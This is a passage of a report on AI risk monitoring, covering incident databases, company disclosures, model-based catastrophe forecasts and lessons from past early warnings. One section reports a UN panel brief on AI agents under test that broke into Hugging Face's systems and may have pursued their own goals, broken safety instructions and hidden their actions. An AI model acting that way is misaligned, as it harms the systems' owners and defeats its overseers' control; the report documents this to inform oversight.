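| Observatory | Data from all the others, if they share it | Nothing |

An observatory has a wider view than a regulator but depends on other people's cooperation. A regulator can demand information, but usually only from one industry, and it may struggle to interpret what it gets. In a Financial Stability Board survey, financial authorities reported difficulty agreeing on a definition of AI and judging how critical an AI service was.

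The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) illustrates the difference between warning and compelling. The board, which does not supervise individual banks, warned in June 2026 that AI could turn a software flaw into a working attack within minutes or hours, a task that had taken experts days or weeks. The European Central Bank, which supervises banks, asked the most important ones to produce action plans by 31 October.

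The power to demand reports helps only if the rules cover the right events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the EU's AI Act and SB 53, a California law on advanced models, mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer may know about a theft without learning that it led to injuries, which a hospital may treat without knowing about the theft.

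Gomez and colleagues also used ten cases to test their rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". One of the escalated cases was a series of Russian influence campaigns, which intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors had uncovered. Gomez and colleagues conclude that pooling every AI developer's data would not have revealed it. This is a good reason for an observatory to look beyond AI companies, though it would still need access to the intelligence.

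### One monitoring cycle

Suppose the payments provider goes offline at 2 p.m. on a Friday, when many firms pay wages, and rent is due the following Friday. All the figures for this country are invented.

The provider reports the outage to the financial regulator, which tells the observatory. The EU's rules for financial firms, as Gomez and colleagues summarise them, judge an incident's seriousness by measures such as whether it affects more than 10 percent of users or lasts more than 24 hours. The outage meets the first measure immediately and the second on Saturday afternoon. A separate proposal for AI incidents, described in Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026), would allow 72 hours for reporting, so the observatory might not hear about the outage until Monday afternoon.

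These thresholds identify a serious outage but not a cascade. To detect a cascade, the observatory tracks the share of wages paid late at firms that do *not* use the provider. That share is normally 1 percent, and the observatory's alarm is set at 5 percent. By Monday evening it is 6 percent. Calculating the share requires the provider's customer list and the banks' wage data, and no single company holds both.

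An alarm triggered by changes from the normal level also suits slow harms that never produce a distinct incident. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. An alarm triggered by the mere existence of such harm would sound constantly, so they propose responding to abnormal changes in its rate, severity or distribution.

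The observatory then checks whether the outage caused the late wages. It divides the firms that do not use the provider into two groups of equal size. In the group that sells mainly to the provider's customers, 11 percent of wages are late, compared with the usual 1 percent in the other group. This is good evidence that missing payments spread the harm, since a general problem at the banks would probably have affected both groups.

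It may take weeks to establish whether AI contributed to the attack. Gomez and colleagues make AI's involvement the first test in their rules, although they allow for different levels of confidence. An observatory that applied this test strictly could discard the outage before anyone knew how the attacker had found the flaw. The rules are meant to identify incidents that need an international response, so they could also exclude a severe outage confined to one country. It would be better to warn about wages and rent immediately, state that AI's role is unknown, and investigate it separately.

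At noon on Tuesday, with a million workers still unpaid, the observatory issues its warning. Based on earlier outages, it expects 2 percent of the workers to miss their rent if they receive money by Friday and 12 percent if they do not, a difference of 100,000 people. Emergency advances would take two days to arrange, so the government has until noon on Wednesday to decide.

The observatory sends the warning to the finance minister, who can guarantee the advances, and copies the central bank. A warning addressed to "the authorities" might leave each office waiting for another to act. In its June warning, which it called one "of a general nature", the European Systemic Risk Board asked the authorities responsible for payment systems to make sure those systems were protected, but set no deadline. That approach is reasonable for a danger that will last years, but it would not get the workers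 paid by Friday.

Existing proposals specify some of these steps and leave others open.

| Step | What proposals specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Receive data | Incident reports and registries (Mulgan and colleagues) | Who must supply data on wages, rent or trust, and how quickly |
| Detect a crossed threshold | Severity and spread across borders (Gomez and colleagues) | A threshold for harm that spreads between domains |
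| Check causes | Whether AI was involved, and with what confidence (Gomez and colleagues) | How to show that one harm caused the next |
| Issue a warning | Quick assessments and an annual report (Mulgan and colleagues) | Who approves an urgent warning, and whether to publish it |
| Name a recipient | Governments in general (Mulgan and colleagues) | Which office should act, and by when |

The easiest gap to fill would be the lack of a recipient, because an observatory and the finance ministry could agree in advance on who would receive a warning about unpaid wages and what that person could do. Obtaining the data would be much harder, because banks and the provider would need a legal basis for sharing confidential records within days.

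Mulgan and colleagues also do not describe how GAIO would check its predictions afterwards. In this case, the observatory can check because it made two forecasts, one with the advances and one without. If the minister pays the advances and 3 percent of workers miss their rent, the observatory should compare that figure with its forecast of 2 percent, not with the 12 percent it expected if nobody acted.

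## What existing monitors have found

Nobody has built the global observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed in 2023, but several organisations already do part of its work. Some read company reports or collect news of accidents, and others forecast catastrophes or review research. Much of their data is what people write about AI, which can change faster than the harm AI causes.

### What British companies write about AI

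Jaworski and Sutton's AI Risk Observatory searches the annual reports of companies listed in the UK. These reports are useful data because the law requires companies to describe their main risks, boards are responsible for the contents, and the format changes little from year to year. The October 2026 study covers 9,821 reports that 1,362 companies published between 2020 and early 2026.

A keyword search found 24,189 passages containing terms such as "machine learning" or "chatbot". A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then labelled each passage by whether it described the company's use of AI, a risk from AI, an AI supplier or harm that AI had already caused. It also rated how specific each passage about risk was. A statement that AI "may impact our business" counts as boilerplate. A substantive passage must describe a specific mechanism and give details such as concrete controls or measurable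 targets, for example a sum set aside to bring three AI systems into line with the AI Act by a given date.

| Year | Reports that mention a risk from AI | Reports rated substantive on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| 2023 | 9.8% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 41.2% | 4.3% |

A report is rated substantive only if most of its risk passages are, so a report with one detailed passage and three vague ones doesn't count. The share of reports with at least one detailed passage is probably higher than the 4.3 percent rated substantive. Among reports that mention AI risk, the substantive share has stayed at about a tenth every year since 2023.

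The annual reports almost never mention harm that has already happened. The language model flagged such harm in seven reports, but Jaworski and Sutton read the passages and found that only four of those reports described real incidents. They conclude that annual reports are the wrong place to look for incidents, not that incidents are rare.

### How far to trust the labels

To test the language model, one person labelled 474 of the passages by hand and identified 101 about a risk from AI. The model found about 98 of these, a recall of 97 percent. It also wrongly labelled about 22 others as being about risk, so 82 percent of its risk labels were right, a measure called precision. In total, it counted roughly 120 risk passages instead of 101.

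An overcount of that size would not affect the trend if it were the same every year. Nobody knows whether it was, because the test passages came from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024. Still, changes in the model's accuracy are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold rise. Comparisons between labels are less reliable. For the use of AI, precision was only 57 percent, and the model labelled about 250 passages when the correct number was 147. The published figures show that 45.2 percent of reports in 2025 described using AI and 41.2 percent mentioned a risk from it, but mentions of risk could in fact have been more common.

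The recall of 97 percent applies only to passages that the keyword search found. Both steps miss a company that writes about its "intelligent systems" without using any of the listed terms. The test may also overstate the model's accuracy, because Jaworski and Sutton re-examined only the passages on which the person and the model disagreed, which left any mistakes they shared uncorrected.

In the test, the model wrongly labelled 40 of the 474 passages as harm. At that rate it would have labelled about 2,000 passages in the whole collection as harm, but it labelled only nine. The paper's main text does not explain the difference. If the test used different instructions for the model or a different cut-off, the precision and recall figures may not describe the main run exactly.

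The figures for each type of risk, such as the finding that 25.7 percent of reports in 2025 mentioned a cyber risk from AI, are even less reliable than the total. Jaworski and Sutton measured agreement on the ten risk categories by dividing the number of categories that both the person and the model chose by the number that either chose. The average was 0.33, which is the score when the person chooses only cybersecurity and the model chooses cybersecurity, regulation and reputation.

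### Why mentions can rise faster than danger

The biggest jump, from 9.8 to 30.4 percent, came in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after ChatGPT's release. Companies were using more AI by then, so the risk itself may have grown. But much of the jump could also have come from directors reading about AI in the news or wanting to show regulators that they were aware of it. Companies also have a reason to mention the risk only vaguely, because specifics can expose them to lawsuits or alarm their investors.

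A comparison between stock markets supports this explanation. In 2025, 57.8 percent of reports from London's Main Market mentioned a risk from AI, compared with 6.4 percent on AIM, a market for smaller companies with lighter governance rules. Main Market reports were also more likely to describe using AI, but less than twice as likely (55.6 against 30.4 percent), so a difference in use cannot easily explain the ninefold difference in reported risk.

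A company report that omits the risks of AI can be more worrying than one that mentions them. More than half of the reports from data infrastructure companies described using AI, but only 2 of 20 mentioned a risk from it. Among energy companies, 28 of 140 did. A failure in either sector would spread widely.

The names of suppliers are the most useful part of the data for anticipating a common-cause failure. In 2025, 98 reports named Microsoft as a supplier of AI, 47 named Google, 42 Amazon and 38 OpenAI. However, only 19.2 percent of reports named or referred to any supplier, and 65 reports indicated that the company relied on one without naming it. The data suggest that companies share a few suppliers, but they cannot show how many companies would stop working if one of those suppliers failed.

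A new UK requirement could help show why the reports are vague. For financial years beginning in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare whether their most important internal controls worked. AIM companies are exempt. If Main Market reports become more specific and AIM reports do not, weak requirements would explain the vagueness better than ignorance would.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

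Companies also discuss AI outside their annual reports. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched company websites as well, looking for the 24 risks they had asked experts to rate. They examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. A language model coded the 539 documents, most collected in early 2026, and people checked every result.

Of the 100 largest companies, 68 acknowledged at least one of the risks, as did about 35 of the 100 companies randomly sampled from the other 900. Each sampled company represents nine, so the estimate for the largest 1,000 is (68 + 9 × 35) / 1,000, or about 38 percent. The remaining 62 percent, by this estimate, acknowledged none, with a margin of error of plus or minus 8 percentage points.

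Across all the risks, companies' acknowledgement of a risk was uncorrelated with how severe experts considered it. Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged discrimination, 35 acknowledged weapons and cyberattacks, and four acknowledged dangerous capabilities. None acknowledged power centralisation or competitive dynamics, although experts had rated both among the five most severe risks.

Companies may be aware of the risks they omit, although Saeri and colleagues call these omissions blind spots. Companies use annual reports to tell investors what could hurt the company, whereas the experts were rating harm to the world. Power centralisation, for example, mostly hurts other people and may even benefit the company. Consistent with this, companies acknowledged more of the risks to which experts thought their own sector was vulnerable. The sample also leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek,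 which were not publicly listed when the team drew it.

The category closest to cascading risk is multi-agent risk, which includes failures that spread between connected AI systems. One company in the top 100 acknowledged multi-agent risk.

The two disclosure studies produced similar figures, though much of the similarity must be luck because they count different risks. In Britain, 68.6 percent of reports from FTSE 100 companies mentioned a risk from AI in 2025, and 68 percent of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged at least one. The most common category in the British study, losing business to competitors with better AI, has no equivalent in the other study's list of 24 risks.

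### Counting incidents in the news

Incident monitors track harm that has already happened. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws its cases from reputable international news outlets. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, so that an accident covered by many articles is counted only once. Software then sorts the incidents by features such as country, sector, type of harm and severity, according to the OECD's announcement of the monitor.

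The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses cases that experts and members of the public submit to the AI Incident Database. The tracker's *How is AI harming us?* says that a language model has classified 1,600 of these cases by risk, cause and severity. The AI Incident Database describes this classification as a proof of concept, and TIME reported that nobody had fully validated it.

Both sources depend heavily on what becomes public. For many of the first cases in the AI Incident Database, a research assistant ran Google searches and opened relevant links from the first three pages of results. Readers are therefore told to treat the database's contents as "public incidents", not as all the incidents that have occurred.

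Suppose AI causes 1,000 incidents every year, and journalists report 2 percent of them in the first year and 6 percent in the third. The count of reported incidents triples from 20 to 60, although nothing has become more dangerous. The count can also fall without any drop in actual incidents, if editors tire of a type of story that has become routine.

Shares of coverage are even harder to interpret. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and identifies those whose share of coverage is rising, falling or intermittent. If reported cyberattacks rise from 100 to 150 while reported deepfakes rise from 100 to 400, cyberattacks fall from 50 to 27 percent of the combined total, even though more of them are reported.

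Researchers could estimate the total number of incidents, including unrecorded ones, by comparing two monitors' lists, as ecologists estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. If one monitor lists 400 incidents from one year, the other lists 100, and 50 appear on both, the estimated total is 400 × 100 / 50 = 800. The method assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. News coverage puts the same famous cases on both lists, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. An incident that no journalist hears about would probably be on neither list.

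Journalists also favour sudden events with an obvious culprit, such as a chatbot giving a teenager dangerous advice, and rarely report that a firm has quietly stopped recruiting graduates. Incident counts are therefore much more useful for learning what kinds of harm are possible than for measuring whether harm is increasing.

### Weekly forecasts by AI models

A monitor can also forecast future harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has AI models estimate the probability of various catastrophes every week. Each model searches the web, then submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources.

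AIRO uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and takes no more than one from each family. At launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO publishes the median of the four forecasts, which is the average of the middle two. Because the models come from only two companies, they may well make the same mistakes.

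The table shows the 10 September forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Here, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 times the Delphi survey's threshold of one million deaths. The experts answered similar questions in May and June.

| By the end of | AI catastrophe: AIRO | AI catastrophe: experts | Any catastrophe: AIRO | Any catastrophe: experts |
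|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | not given |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The AI models' forecasts of the risk are higher than the experts' at every date in the table. For 2100, they are higher even than the 10 percent median among experts who were told to assume rapid progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Some of those experts expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one could kill so many people.

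AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. Each model predicts the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then re-estimates the risks assuming the score is higher or lower than predicted. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of the models' predictions, their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47 to about 0.67 percent. Better AI may not be the cause of the increase, since a surprisingly high score could also indicate fiercer competition or weaker regulation, either of which could raise the risk in other ways.

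### Whether good forecasters can judge rare catastrophes

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. In July 2026 a model matched highly skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20 points.

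Anyone can check forecasts on ordinary questions against the answers, but forecasts of catastrophe are harder to check. A probability of 0.47 percent implies 47 catastrophes among 10,000 comparable worlds, and a probability of 0.3 percent implies 30. Only one world exists, so if it reaches 2031 without a catastrophe, both forecasts will look equally good.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using simulated worlds. They paused 15 cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity at two points each, then ran the simulation forward 1,000 times from each point with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event occurred gave a close estimate of its true probability. They then gave 24 AI models a description of each paused city and asked them to forecast what would happen next. On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability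 averaged 1.5 percent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 percent. The more capable models overestimated less.

This evidence does not justify dividing AIRO's figures by ten. Lee and colleagues chose the 940 questions because their true probabilities were low, and any imperfect forecaster will look too pessimistic on questions chosen that way. Suppose half of all events have a 1 percent chance and half have a 9 percent chance, and a forecaster who cannot tell them apart says 5 percent every time. These forecasts are right on average but five times too high for the rarer events. The models in the experiment also mostly ran on their lowest reasoning settings and were given only the description of the city, whereas AIRO's models do their own research.

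Models also forecast sudden reversals poorly, which matters for cascades. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) tested models on series in which fast growth suddenly stopped, including epidemics, American house prices before the 2008 crash, and hyperinflation. More capable models made worse forecasts because they extended the growth further. When forecasting Brazil's inflation in the late 1980s, one model wrote that a currency reform might end it, but still followed the trend and gave central estimates about seven million times too high. Scores based on yes-or-no questions, which most forecasting tests use, did not reveal the problem.

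The same researchers' later results complicate this finding. In May, more capable models did worse on long-range forecasts in the strategy game FreeCiv, and their upper estimates were too high. In November's *ForecastBench-Sim*, more capable models did better at every range in the same game, and their upper estimates were too low. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain the contradiction, but it is not yet known whether AI forecasts of runaway processes tend to be too high or too low.

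Conditional forecasts could in principle supply the couplings between domains that the Delphi survey did not ask about, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Lee and colleagues told models a true fact about the later course of a FreeCiv game and let them revise their forecasts. When the fact made a real difference, the models moved in the right direction about 90% of the time. But a coupling measures the size of the change, which the models misjudged so badly that their accuracy did not improve on average. They did better in an epidemic simulation that described the disease and the vaccine, which suggests that knowing the mechanism helps.

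*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should give forecasts of this kind no weight in their decisions. The best reply is that changes in AIRO's figures might be informative even if their level is wrong, because a constant bias would cancel out. That works only while the same models make the forecasts. In September's figures, the four forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 6. Suppose they were 1.5, 5, 7 and 7.5. If the model behind the lowest forecast were replaced by one that forecast 7.2, the median would rise to 7.1 with no change in the world. Running the old and new sets of models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of a jump came from the replacement.

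### The UN panel's first two publications

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, sooner than its annual timetable suggested. The report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence to act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, security, and human rights and democracy. The panel's next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027.

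Between these reports, the panel can publish briefs on urgent topics. The first brief is about an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, identifies three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it. All three were present in this incident, which happened in a real system instead of a laboratory.

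The panel's default interpretation is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. Better isolation of test systems would fix the first problem, but it might not stop an agent that understands its safeguards and plans around them. One incident is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributed, although the panel notes that researchers have observed misaligned goals elsewhere. The panel does not predict a severe loss of control.

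The brief came out on 21 September. The press release dates the breach only to "this summer", so if that means June to August, the panel took between three and sixteen weeks, which is fast for an international scientific body. The panel released an unedited version, and its findings do not need the UN's approval. World leaders were also gathering in New York at the time, which may have influenced the date. A few weeks is soon enough to change how companies test their next models, but far too slow to contain a breach.

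### What no monitor records

Narrow monitors can be more exact. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, produced an index that rates AI tools for biology, such as programs that design proteins, by their potential for misuse. Researchers can list such tools and examine them one at a time, which they cannot do with public trust. But the index covers only an early step towards harm, and it was not designed to show what an engineered outbreak would do to hospitals, markets or governments.

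Incident counts also don't account for how much AI is used. If incidents double while the use of AI quadruples, each use has become half as risky, but the count shows only the doubling. None of these monitors is known to have set in advance the level at which its figures would trigger an alarm, so nobody can calculate how often it would miss a crisis or raise a false alarm.

The largest gap in existing monitoring is harm that spreads from one domain to another. If the hypothetical attack on the payments provider took place, the OECD's monitor could list it as soon as journalists connected the outage with AI. The estimates of cyber risk from AIRO's models might rise the following week, and the provider's annual report might mention the attack a year later. None of them would record the late wages and unpaid rent that followed elsewhere.

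Each entry in these monitors describes one company, one event or one probability. Measuring a coupling requires at least one measurement of the first harm and one of the second. The supplier names that Jaworski and Sutton collected show which companies might fail together, and AIRO's conditional forecasts give models' estimates of how one change would alter the chance of another. Neither contains an observed case of harm passing from one domain to another.

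## Whether a central observatory would warn in time

None of the existing monitors records harm passing from one domain to another, so an observatory that did would add something new. Whether it would give people time to act is a separate question. The case that it would depends on five premises:

1. Cascades leave signs before they become hard to reverse.
2. Analysts can distinguish those signs from noise and trace them to AI.
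3. The observatory can get the data it needs.
4. One body sees what separate monitors miss.
5. Someone with enough power acts on the warning.

If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 33 percent. The fourth premise is less essential than the others, because separate monitors could still give the warning if it were false. That would weaken the case for centralisation but not for monitoring.

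The first premise is fairly safe for slow stresses, such as growing dependence on a few suppliers, but doubtful for triggers, such as the PHP attacks that began four days before the fix. The second is weaker, because most alarms about rare crises are false and economists still disagree about whether AI has slowed hiring. But people can act on some warnings without establishing a link to AI. In the payments case, the unpaid workers could get their advances while AI's role was still unknown.

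### Secrecy in companies and governments

AI companies hold much of the data on how people use their models and what happens as a result. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's website, cites a review that found major developers publish almost nothing about these effects. Companies also employ most of the people who could interpret the data. The share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42 percent in 2011 to under 20 percent in 2022.

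Voluntary sharing would help less than it seems, because the company with the worst figures has the most reason to withhold them. Suppose ten developers of equal size each know how often criminals misuse their models. Nine report 1 case per 100,000 conversations, and the tenth, which has 20, declines to report. The observatory would publish an average of 1 case per 100,000 when the true average is 2.9.

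*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) suggests that trusted intermediaries could collect sensitive data from companies, then combine and anonymise it before publication. This could reassure a company that fears leaking secrets to competitors, but it would do little to reassure one that fears what the figures show. Getting that company to report would require a legal duty, perhaps combined with protection from penalties for what it discloses.

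Governments can be just as secretive. Around 1 August 2026, the US government finished a framework for testing advanced AI models before their release, but it had not published the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. The request also covered information about the participating companies and the framework's legal basis, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

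The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, including the seven-page framework itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records came to 60 pages. The government cited exemptions for classified material, material that other laws protect, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government withheld the records despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

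An observatory could use those seven pages. Tests of what AI models can do are among the few cyber indicators that might give weeks or months of warning. But an observatory can't tell whether a delayed release is a sign of danger unless it knows which test results would cause a delay.

The refusal is weaker evidence about what an observatory could see in confidence. Governments often give trusted bodies information they withhold from the public, and publishing a test's details could help developers prepare for it. But an observatory that relied on confidential access might need the government's permission to issue a warning based on what it saw.

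The third premise therefore holds for public statistics and for data that companies will sell or share, such as payroll records. It mostly fails for model tests and military AI. The banks' wage data in the payments case fall in between, because legislators could give an observatory a right to them.

### What joining the data would add

Suppose a crisis has a 2 percent chance of starting in a given year, and three monitors in different domains each see a sign that is twice as likely before a crisis as in a quiet year. Each monitor, looking only at its own sign, would put the chance of a crisis at about 4 percent and probably say nothing. Someone who saw all three signs would multiply the odds by eight and put the chance at 14 percent, provided the signs were independent. If one recession had produced all three, that figure would be too high, but only someone who saw them together could check.

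A central body would also reduce the number of data-sharing agreements. Twelve organisations would need 66 agreements if every pair shared data directly, but only 12 if they all shared through one hub.

However, an observatory's staff may collect data in one place and still not analyse them together. Before the 2008 crash, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied both national economies and financial markets. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) found that the Fund's financial stability report had identified some of the risks that later emerged, but that its main economic forecast did not reflect them. The Fund worried about large trade imbalances without linking them to the dangers building up inside banks. The evaluation attributed these failures partly to a "silo mentality" and a review process that failed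 to "connect the dots".

### Capture, failure and surveillance

A central observatory would be worth trying to control, because a government embarrassed by its findings would have only one body to influence. Famine monitoring has had this problem for years. *Five levels of famine prevention* notes that national governments often lead the analysis that classifies food crises, even though they have a stake in the result. Bailey's *Managing Famine Risk*, a 2013 report for the think tank Chatham House, describes how Ethiopia's government routinely lowered the yearly estimates of the country's food aid needs, then had to raise them again. It also describes how President Mamadou Tandja of Niger refused to acknowledge his country's 2005 food crisis and said that his people "look well fed".

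Pressure can also be subtler. After the Asian crisis of the 1990s, the IMF launched an exercise to find vulnerable countries but left out the advanced economies, where the 2008 crisis began, even though members of its board had asked it to include them.

A single body can also be wrong. If three independent monitors each missed 40 percent of crises, all three would miss the same crisis only 6.4 percent of the time. But three monitors would also raise more false alarms. If each raised one in 10 percent of quiet years, at least one monitor would do so in about 27 percent of them, and someone would have to judge which alarms to take seriously. A single observatory that stored everyone's payment records and details of their unrepaired software flaws would also be an obvious target for hackers.

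The third danger is that a government could use the data to control its citizens. A database linking people's wages, rent and political opinions would show who was poor, angry and easy to pressure. Chinese police bought more facial-recognition software after unrest, and a good forecast of unrest would let police like these buy it beforehand. Laws can limit who uses the data, but a government that is weakening its courts, one of the harms the observatory is supposed to detect, can change or ignore those laws.

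It is safer not to collect the records at all. In the payments case, the observatory needs only the share of wages paid late in each of two groups of firms. Banks could calculate the totals themselves and send them without names. But nobody can regroup totals afterwards, so the observatory would have to know in advance which connection it was looking for.

### The Carnegie–Oxford proposal for two reports

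Pouget and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. Its main conclusion is that no single organisation can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the requirements for doing so conflict.

Involving governments wins their support but slows the work, as it does at the IPCC, and can weaken the findings. Covering benefits as well as risks would win over countries that want to develop their own AI, but would leave less room to discuss the most advanced systems. Relying on peer-reviewed research protects quality but excludes much of the newest information, which companies hold.

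The paper therefore recommends two reports. Governments and scientists would write one together through the UN, covering a broad range of topics over several years. Independent scientists would write the other at least once a year, covering only the risks of advanced AI. The two could share advisers and events, but neither should have to wait for the other. The paper rates three possible hosts for the independent report. In these ratings, "robustness" means the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

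| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

No host rates well on everything, and the ratings are first impressions from 2024. One of the paper's expectations also looks weaker now. The paper advised the UN against a purely scientist-led process, partly because the UN seemed unlikely to match the speed and technical depth of a separate body. The UN created a panel of scientists anyway, and the panel published its first brief within weeks or months of the incident it examined.

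The paper is about periodic reports on research, not warnings about events in progress. The conflict between speed and political approval would be worse for warnings, so if anything the paper's conclusion applies more strongly to an observatory. A network would also help with the dangers described above, because each member could keep its own sensitive records and a government would have to capture several bodies at once.

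Networks also have a weakness, because each member can leave the warning to someone else. Bailey describes this problem among the many agencies and governments that receive famine warnings, where months of notice left time for "buck-passing". A reasonable compromise would be to leave the data with many organisations and make one small office responsible for combining their totals and issuing the warning. That office would need much less data than the central observatory that Mulgan and colleagues proposed.

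### Somalia, 2010–2011

In August 2010 the USAID-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) predicted poor rains in East Africa, according to the Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011). FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) describes 11 months of warnings from the network and a UN-managed unit, including a specific famine warning in March 2011. The UN declared famine in southern Somalia on 20 July. About 258,000 people died, and the evidence in *Facing famine* suggests the worst of the dying was over before the declaration.

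Detection worked in the 2011 Somalia famine, but the response failed. *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013) lists five things aid agencies need to respond in time: staff in the area, access to the people at risk, the capacity to help them, money and legal protection. All five were in short supply. The World Food Programme had left the area in January 2010, after attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups were taking food aid. Al-Shabaab, the militant group that controlled much of the south, then banned it from returning. Aid workers feared prosecution under American anti-terrorism law if they worked in al-Shabaab's territory. Funding fell by half between 2008 and 2011, and agencies did not increase their joint appeal because they thought a larger one was politically unrealistic.

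A more accurate forecast would have removed few of these obstacles. It might have helped donors who struggled with probabilities and wanted a definite death toll. But Bailey argues that delay was often rational for donors. A donor that acts early risks criticism for wasting money or letting it reach an enemy, and a donor that waits can hope another will pay.

The declaration did bring in a large amount of aid, so governments can respond to a clear official signal. But the formal definition of famine includes a high death rate, so the signal could come only when many people were already dying.

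### Covid-19, 2019–2020

On 30 December 2019 the health authorities in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The next day the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak by three routes: an enquiry from Taiwan's disease control agency, a post on a disease-monitoring website, and a public bulletin that its China office noticed. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness & Response's *COVID-19* (2021) gives this chronology. Any one of the three routes would have been enough to alert the WHO, which illustrates the value of having several monitors.

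The WHO alerted all governments on 5 January 2020. Its emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. The panel thinks the outbreak probably met the criteria by then. The WHO made the declaration, the highest alert the rules allow, on 30 January, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. The panel calls February "a lost month" because most governments still did little until March.

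The outbreak was detected quickly once doctors noticed the cluster, although the virus may already have been circulating. The panel judged that the formal alert came about a week late, and the response came later still. It gives two reasons why governments lost a month. They did not understand the threat or know what to do about it, and "wait and see" seemed to have fewer downsides than acting without certainty. Many reacted only after the WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, a word that does not appear in the emergency rules.

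Some countries received the same warning as everyone else but did much better, especially in East and Southeast Asia, where governments had built central health agencies and clear chains of command after the 2003 SARS epidemic.

### The 2008 financial crisis

The financial warnings were less precise. In August 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then the IMF's chief economist, told central bankers that banks unsure of one another's losses might stop lending to each other. MoneyWeek's *Don't believe the excuses* notes how closely this matches what happened. Wolf's *Lessons to be learnt from the financial crisis* (2008) acknowledges that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, had also warned for years about fast growth in credit and asset prices. William White, the BIS's economic adviser at the time, told YPFS (2026), a Yale programme on financial stability, that the BIS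 had put its concerns in public reports and in internal papers for central bankers, including those at the US Federal Reserve.

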